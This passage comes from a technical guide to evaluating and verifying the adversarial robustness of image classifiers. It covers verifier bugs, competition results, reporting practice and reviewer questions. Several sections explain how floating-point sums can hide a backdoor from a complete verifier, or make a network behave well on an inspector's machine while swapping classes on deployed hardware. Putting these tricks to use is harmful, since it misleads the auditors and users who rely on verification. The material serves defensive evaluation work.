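3. At the same time, train the network to answer correctly on the points that PGD finds. Keep the attacked points from the last 300 rounds of training, since training only on new ones tends to undo what the network learned from the old ones.
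4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. Discard the planted points that these attacks expose.

Each network also has ten ordinary inputs, so that developers can't assume every proof is false. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly classified input, while the radii were 0.5 and 0.2. These 206 inputs also show that a model can resist very strong standard attacks without being robust.

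The table gives the number of false proofs with a limit of 100 seconds per input. There were none for the fully connected networks or the convolutional networks with ordinary ReLUs.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 planted) | Tanh units (18) | Transformers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
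| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and averages the values inside it, and the library assumed that the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library silently returned wrong bounds. Its developers have fixed this, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect the link to Gurobi again, but they haven't found the exact cause.

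The 2026 competition recorded incorrect results for eight of its 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues list 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

A low count of incorrect results is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox, which is unsound by design, reported 204 proofs and had only two incorrect results. ACT had ten, but it was not entered in the competition's own set of planted counterexamples. That set contains no transformers, so it cannot expose an error like Marabou's in 2023.

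### Rounding inside the verifier

Networks usually run in single precision, a number format with 24 binary digits. At 16,777,216, which is 2^24, the digits run out, and the next number that the format can hold is 16,777,218. The order of a sum then affects its value:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down, so the 1 disappears. The same thing happens with larger numbers in double precision, which has 53 binary digits.

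In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used such a sum to hide a backdoor. They started with the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had calculated an exact robust accuracy of 95.62% at radius 0.1. They added units that compute 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, and that make the network output the next digit up whenever the result is 1. The running network adds the 1 last, so the backdoor works. MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, relies on a general solver that may add the terms in another order and lose the 1.

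That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and an attack within a radius of 0.1 can brighten it enough to trigger the backdoor. The true robust accuracy was therefore 0%, but MIPVerify reported 95.62%. Zombori and colleagues also got false proofs for a simpler version of the network with all three solvers they tried.

Because a weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, Zombori and colleagues also spread a weight of about that size over 50 layers, so that the individual weights averaged only about 2. This version, too, was almost never detected.

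Their remedy is to randomly change every weight by up to a billionth of its value before verification. This did not affect the original network's accuracy, but it stops the two huge numbers from cancelling. About half the time, the backdoor stays off permanently. Otherwise it still works, but in their test the verifier exposed it on 98.3% of images. The developer should deploy the altered network, because that is the one the verifier checked. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

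Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false proofs without tampering with the network. They darkened an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then used MIPVerify to find the point in the ball where the margin was almost zero. From there, they changed the pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running network misclassified the image. This worked in 82 of 320 cases across two datasets and five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution. The least precise implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

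These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so we can't estimate from the 82 cases how often ordinary proofs fail. Suppose the smallest margins that a verifier proves for a set of test images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding can change a margin by 0.00001. Then about one proof in 100,000 is at risk. In half precision, which rounds 8,192 times as coarsely, about one in 12 would be at risk.

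Looser verifiers have some protection against false proofs because their bounds usually leave a margin. CROWN, an early form of linear bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still got a false proof from CROWN by building a network designed to produce one.

Most verifiers still assume exact arithmetic, but some tools now account for rounding. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point computation when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) bounds how much each layer can stretch distances, tracks the rounding error in that calculation, and proves that the computed bound is never too low.

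### When the deployed program computes something else

If a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, its range always contains the exact result. The running program may still produce a number outside that range.

Suppose a network computes its margin as (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 − 0.5 for every input. A verifier that works in double precision makes no rounding error and proves that the margin is 0.5, which is the exact value. If the deployed program works in single precision, it loses the 1 and gets −0.5, so its answer is always wrong. Using the same precision in the verifier helps only if the order of operations is also the same. A single-precision verifier that subtracts the large numbers first also gets 0.5. One that follows the program's order gets a range of −0.5 to 1.5 and correctly reports that it can't prove the margin is positive.

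Someone who wants to deceive a verifier can use such a sum to make a network behave well on the inspector's machine but swap its classes on a machine that adds in a different order or with fewer digits. To rule this out, a verifier would have to cover every order the hardware might use. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 different ways, and on parallel hardware the order may change from one run to the next.

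This shows that a proof about exact arithmetic does not guarantee anything about an arbitrary network on an arbitrary machine, but it is not evidence that a normally trained network is likely to fail. Murray tested both kinds of network with a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate comes from the network's own rounding.

Murray tested three normally trained networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The falsely certified inputs were images that Murray had moved almost onto the decision boundary. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no image that the running network classified differently.

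Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million causes large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. With similar changes, it refuted 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified images. The search may have missed other false certificates.

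A developer who verifies a network they trained themselves in single precision therefore has more reason to worry about bugs than about rounding, but an inspector who receives a network from a supplier has to consider both.

One alternative is to verify the program's code, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on this. The 2025 benchmark has 912 tasks, and no verifier correctly proved more than 76. Most results were inconclusive. One tool, PeSCo, also reported between 10 and 27 false proofs, depending on how it modelled mathematical functions.

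### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also affects counterexamples. A verifier may find an input with a margin of −0.000001, while another program computes +0.000001 for the same input. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem, because a property can hold inside the original limits and fail just outside them.

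The two-input model from the section on verifiers shows how a tolerance on the input can admit a counterexample to a true robustness claim. At ε = 0.49999 the model's smallest margin is 0.00002, so it is robust. The input (1, −0.00005) has a margin of −0.0001, but its distance is 0.50005, which is 0.00006 more than ε. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have to accept this input as a counterexample, even though a verifier that reported a proof would also be right.

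In 2026, the input had to meet the original limits exactly. The organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained networks. If the output broke the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was correct and could be used to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. If the output was within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but no other tool lost points.

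The tolerance can no longer cause a robust input to be officially classed as not robust. Results in borderline cases still depend on the chosen software, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. A counterexample that works in ONNX Runtime may fail on the deployed system, so an evaluator should run every counterexample there too.

### Safeguards for a proof

A second verifier can catch a bug in the first if the two share little code. NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling error in α,β-CROWN, because both used the faulty library. PyRAT would have been a better choice, since it reported no false proofs on those networks. But often no second verifier can confirm the hardest proofs. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 proofs and PyRAT 1,586, so PyRAT failed to confirm at least 396 of α,β-CROWN's proofs. Two verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can also agree on a proof that doesn't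 hold for the running program.

Planted counterexamples can test a verifier without another tool. The evaluator should plant them in networks with the same types of layer as the real one, because a bug may affect only one type. A faulty verifier can pass this test. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both still used the faulty library, but neither reported a false proof on another average-pooling network with ten planted counterexamples. The competition also has 100 networks that encode 3SAT formulas with known answers, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. Its organisers plan to explore using known answers to judge the tools.

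Some verifiers write a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the two-input model at ε = 0.45, the proof would list the two cases of the split and show how the input limits lead to a positive margin in each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that the arithmetic is right, so the check doesn't depend on the search being free of bugs. The list of cases can be enormous for a large network. The organisers of VNN-COMP say that making proofs compulsory is a long-term goal.

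A checked proof covers only the network and arithmetic it describes. Murray tested a formally verified certifier, but its certificates for the altered networks were false in single precision. Murray's own theory accounts for rounding and has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

To allow for rounding, the evaluator can accept a proof only if the proved margin exceeds some minimum. A fixed minimum isn't safe, because a network can multiply its scores by ten million, and the rounding errors grow with them. Verifying at radius 0.1 and claiming 0.09999 has a similar weakness, as Jia and Rinard point out. The minimum has to come from the network's own numbers. For a weighted sum of n terms, a standard bound on the rounding error, in any order of addition, is roughly

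n × 2^−24 × (sum of the absolute values of the terms)

in single precision. With 3,072 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, this is about 0.002. If someone hides +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 among the terms, it rises to about 366, and no ordinary margin would pass.

Murray's certifier applies this idea to a whole network over the entire ball. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. Among the normally trained networks, only the one for CIFAR-10 lost much verified accuracy, and measuring its outputs in double precision beforehand recovered most of that loss. The guarantee assumes standard rounding and fully connected layers, and it excludes units such as tanh, which add their own rounding errors. Some fast convolution methods don't compute plain weighted sums, so they need a different bound.

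Finally, the evaluator should run the attacks on the deployed system, using the same hardware, precision and batch size (the number of inputs processed together) as users will. This is the only safeguard here that tests the running program directly. Even random search would have exposed the MNIST backdoor, because at least a quarter of random points in the ball make the top left pixel brighter than 0.05. But if the trigger had required 40 particular pixels to be that bright, fewer than one random point in a trillion would have activated it.

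## Report the result, and review someone else's

An evaluator who has run several attacks and a verifier has several accuracy figures, and the choice of which to report can change how robust the model looks. Developers and reviewers most often turn for advice to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The nine researchers who wrote them came from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and included Mądry, who had built well-known defences, and Athalye and Carlini, who had broken such defences. The guidelines grew out of Carlini's 2018 web page, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, which now carries a notice that it is out of date.

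The guidelines begin with principles, such as stating a threat model and assuming that the attacker knows the defence. A three-tier checklist follows. The first tier covers flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, such as having no adaptive attack or not releasing the code. The second covers pitfalls that affect many defences, such as trying no gradient-free attack. The third covers special cases, such as proofs and random noise. The rest of the document gives the reasons for each item. Carlini and colleagues included each one because they knew of broken evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed.

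They also warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and the first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. They expected the common mistakes to change, so they put the text on GitHub for others to revise.

### Have the guidelines helped?

Developers now follow more of the guidelines. Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly all defence papers included an adaptive attack by 2020, and Durgule describes it as standard to report accuracy under attack alongside ordinary accuracy. The guidelines didn't cause all of this change, because adaptive attacks were already spreading in 2018.

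*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the higher bar, which it attributes to the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, has greatly reduced the number of low-quality defences that gain attention, but it gives no count. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that a few principles, such as averaging gradients over a defence's randomness, were enough to break most defences and make evaluations much more reliable. It cites studies from 2018 for this, so the evidence supports the principles more than the document.

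The quality of the attacks has improved less than their number. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they chose. Most of the evaluations that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2022 used attacks that were too weak. SABRE passed peer review in 2024 with a flaw that the first tier of the checklist would have caught. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still describes evaluations as often methodologically flawed, and offers a public ranking of attack implementations so that evaluators can pick ones that work.

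The broken defences were not a random sample. To measure the effect of the guidelines, someone would have to re-evaluate random samples of papers from before and after 2019.

Incentives may matter more than advice. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten proposing new ones. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds that surveys of AI security cite on average 2.15 attack papers per defence paper, but many attack papers present a new kind of attack rather than re-test a published defence. Carlini and colleagues, who created AutoAdvExBench, note that academics usually don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attackers publish breaks of eight or more at once. A weak defence can therefore go unbroken for years because nobody had a reason to attack it.

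### Count input by input

Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks on four images that the model classifies correctly.

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker can use A on the first image and B on the third. The model classifies only the fourth image correctly under both attacks, so its accuracy under attack is 25%.

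In symbols, let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model is right on the image that attack a makes from x, and 0 if it is wrong. Athalye and colleagues recommended in 2018 that evaluators report

mean over x of ( min over a of f(a(x)) )

instead of

min over a of ( mean over x of f(a(x)) ).

In the example, the first formula gives 25% and the second gives 50%. The first can never give a larger number than the second, because the minimum for an image is at most the result of any one attack on it. The two numbers are equal when one attack breaks every image that the others break. According to the 2019 guidelines, they are often very close in practice.

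A reader can't work out the 25% from the two averages, because two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy might together leave anything from 0% to 50%. So the developer should publish a file with a row for every image and a column for every attack. Others can then add a column for a new attack and recompute the combined accuracy.

Counting this way also helps compare defences when one does better against attack X and another against attack Y. The relevant number is how many images each defence still classifies correctly under both attacks, at the same norm and radius.

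### A model report

The defence below is invented. It is a seven-layer ReLU network with certified training.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On at least 60% of the 1,000 listed CIFAR-10 test images, the released network gives the labelled class under every change of ℓ∞ norm at most 2/255 that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the code and weights and wants any wrong answer. |
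| Sample | Random draw from the 10,000 test images, with the seed published. The developers chose all settings on other images. |
| No attack | 820 right (82.0%) |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 724 right |
| PGD on the margin, 400 steps, 10 restarts, for each of nine wrong classes | 701 right |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 748 right |
| PGD started where linear bounds put the lowest margin, 400 steps | 698 right |
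| All four attacks, image by image | 690 right (69.0%) |
| α,β-CROWN on those 690, limit 300 seconds each | 610 proved, 12 new adversarial examples, 68 undecided |
| Robust accuracy | Between 61.0% (verified) and 67.8%, with 6.8% undecided |
| Follow-up | With 50 restarts, PGD on the margin broke 9 of the 12 images and none of the 68. |
| Compute | 11 hours for the attacks and 7 for the verifier, on one A100 |
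| Released | Code, the evaluated weights, software versions, all adversarial examples, and results for each image |

The proofs support the claim, since 61.0% is above 60%, but they don't support the same claim about all 10,000 test images. Using the earlier sampling formula, the range for new images from the same source is 58.0% to 70.7%.

The extra restarts in the follow-up row found most of the adversarial examples that the attacks had missed. This makes it more plausible that the 68 undecided images are robust, but it doesn't prove that any of them are.

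The compute row shows how much more time it might take to narrow the range. The 68 timeouts used 5.7 of the verifier's 7 hours, so doubling the time limit would add at most another 5.7 hours.

For the attack rows, the 2019 guidelines recommend reporting every setting and how the evaluator chose it. They also recommend a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks over a long table of similar ones that nobody adapted to the defence.

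They also ask developers to release the same weights they evaluated, an installation guide and a one-line script that runs the full defence on an input. Without these, getting a defence to run can take longer than attacking it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences as they spent testing them. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied papers with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they got the code for 46 (22%) to run. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong, but it does mean few people will ever check them.

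If the report compares the defence with earlier ones, it should use the lowest accuracy measured for each. When later work has cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the guidelines say to quote 80%. Carlini complained in 2018 that the most common comparison in the literature was between a new defence's 90% accuracy under fixed attacks and an old defence's 10% under adaptive ones.

### What an average hides

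A robust accuracy of 60% might mean 60% in each of ten classes, or 100% in six classes and 0% in the other four. In the second case, an attacker could make a traffic-sign classifier misread every stop sign. The average also doesn't show how close the correctly classified images came to being misclassified. Two models can both have 60% robust accuracy at radius 8/255, but one may drop sharply at 9/255.

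In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measure a critical ε for each image, which is the largest radius at which the model is provably right throughout the ball around that image. To find it, they run a complete verifier at two radii at once. If it proves robustness at the larger radius, they can cancel the smaller query, and if it finds an adversarial example at the smaller radius, they can cancel the larger query. They then search the remaining range in the same way, on a grid with steps of 0.002.

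They did this for twelve small MNIST networks and up to 100 training and 100 test images each, leaving out images that a network got wrong unaltered. Two of the networks changed places as the radius grew. On the training images, the results were:

| Network | Robust at 0.012 | Robust at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

Reporting robust accuracy only at radius 0.012 would have favoured the first network, and reporting it only at 0.04 would have favoured the second. A curve of robust accuracy against radius shows both results.

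The networks also differed in which images they were most robust on. On the test images, the rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.39 and was only 0.13 for one pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that both networks had the same order of images from least to most robust. If certain inputs matter more than others, a developer may therefore prefer a network that is robust on those inputs, even if its average critical radius is lower.

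For eleven of the twelve networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. Bosman and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use this to judge a network without testing many inputs. That would be risky for rare failures, because with about 96 images per network, the standard version of the test rejects a curve only if it is off by about 14 percentage points somewhere. Most of the adversarially trained networks they studied did not fit a log-normal curve.

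The method took about 3.5 hours of processor time per image on average, so 100 images for one small network need around 350 hours. For the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, so many queries ran out of time or memory that the distributions were not dependable. An evaluator of a larger model can draw the curve from attacks instead, but this gives only an upper bound at each radius.

### The 2026 audit with mislabelled training images

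Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also object that robust accuracy describes ordinary images and says nothing about the easiest ones to attack. They plant "canaries", training images with deliberately wrong labels, and test how easily an attack can undo what the model learned from them. For a CIFAR-10 network with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the steps were:

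1. Train a reference model on the unmodified data. For each training image x, compute the margin m(x) between the correct class and the runner-up.
2. Estimate the lowest margin in the ball as m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁, where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This would be exact if the margin were linear.
3. Take the 1% of training images with the lowest estimates, 500 in all, and relabel each as its runner-up class.
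4. Train a new model on the altered data, with adversarial training as usual.
5. Keep the canaries to which the new model gives the planted label. There were 337 of these, or 67.40%.
6. Run twenty-step PGD on each at radius 8/255, aiming for the original, correct label.

The last step succeeded on 307 of the 337, or 91.10%. An ordinary attack at the same radius succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the same model classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

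The two percentages can't be compared directly because they describe different images and different kinds of attack. The 36.82% covers all correctly classified test images. The 91.10% covers only training images that the researchers picked because they looked easy to attack, and whose wrong label the model had learned. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the audit's attack turns a wrong answer into the right one. The audit's attack is probably easier, since the model has learned the right answer for similar pictures from thousands of correctly labelled images.

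One of the paper's experiments suggests that picking vulnerable images explains little of the gap. Jung and Szyller chose the canaries at random and gave them the runner-up label. The model learned only 67 of 500, but the attack still reversed 57 of those, or 85%. But the 67 may already have been ambiguous images. A closer comparison would be to train another model on the original 500 images with their correct labels and count how many an ordinary attack breaks.

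The ranking of defences also depends on the denominator. The recovery rate counts only the planted labels that a model learned. The TRADES model learned 490 of its 500, and the attack reversed 315 of them. That is a recovery rate of 64.29%, which makes TRADES look much better than the method of Mądry and colleagues, at 91.10%. As a share of all the planted images, TRADES is slightly worse, at 63.0% against 61.4%. Neither denominator is clearly right, since a model that never learned a wrong label has arguably resisted it.

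The audit shows that a model with an unremarkable robust accuracy (51.31%) can have learned answers that a small change to the image reverses. At half the usual radius, the attack reversed 61% of the learned canaries. On two certified defences, Jung and Szyller found no adversarial example inside any certified radius, but the certified radii were much smaller on the canaries. With randomized smoothing, the average ℓ2 radius was 0.061 on canaries and 0.449 on ordinary images.

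### A reviewer's questions

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A reader who finds a mistake on line 9 has refuted the proof, even without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw in the attack can reject the evidence without producing an adversarial example. Rejecting the evidence doesn't show that the defence fails, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they broke may still have merit.

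The questions below start with those that can sink a claim.

1. *What would refute the claim?* If the paper gives no norm, radius or attacker, the reviewer should ask for them before reading the results.
2. *Are any of the numbers impossible?* Examples are accuracy that rises under attack, high accuracy at a radius that allows uniform grey, and a smoothing radius beyond the sample limit. This check needs no code.
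3. *Is there an attack or a proof?* If the paper offers only proxies, it has no evidence about the whole ball.
4. *Did anyone attack the final version of the defence?* Carlini's analogy is a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Shifting by 14 defeats the old attack and is no safer. If the developers change the defence after the evaluation, they need a new adaptive attack, as Athalye and colleagues point out.
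5. *Does the attack aim at the answer that users receive?* Some defences add dummy classes to the model's outputs. As *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains, AutoAttack and similar attacks stop once any other class outscores the correct one. A dummy class is the easiest to raise, and reaching it does the defender no harm, so these attacks severely overestimate robustness.
6. *Were the attacks working?* The reviewer should look for the checks on convergence, radius and gradient masking. If they are missing, the reported accuracy may be far too high.
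7. *Can someone else run it?* With working code, a reviewer can try one new attack, or have an AI agent try.
8. *Do the counts add up?* The images that are wrong, broken, proved and undecided should sum to the whole sample, and the attacks and proofs should use the same images and radius.
9. *Does the proof cover the deployed program?* The reviewer should check the verifier's version, its known bugs and the number format. For smoothing, the product has to take the vote.
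10. *How far does the result extend?* A larger random sample, a curve over several radii, results for each class and a second dataset can all make a sound claim more useful.

A reviewer can then match the strength of the conclusion to the evidence. The last column gives the minimum that each kind of evidence establishes if it contains no errors.

| Evidence | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
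| Proxy measures only | Nothing about the whole ball |
| Fixed attacks that fail | These attacks, with these settings, fail on these images |
| Adaptive attacks that fail and pass the checks | Robust accuracy is at most the reported figure, and a serious search found nothing lower |
| A valid adversarial example | The model is not locally robust at that image |
| More valid adversarial examples than the claim allows | The claim is false |
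| Proofs from a sound verifier | The model, in the arithmetic that the proof covers, is locally robust at those images |
| Smoothing certificates | The voting classifier keeps its answer within each radius, with a stated chance of error |
| Critical radii for a sample of images | A lower bound on robust accuracy for that sample at every radius tested |
| Recovered canaries | Small changes can reverse some of the wrong labels that the model learned |
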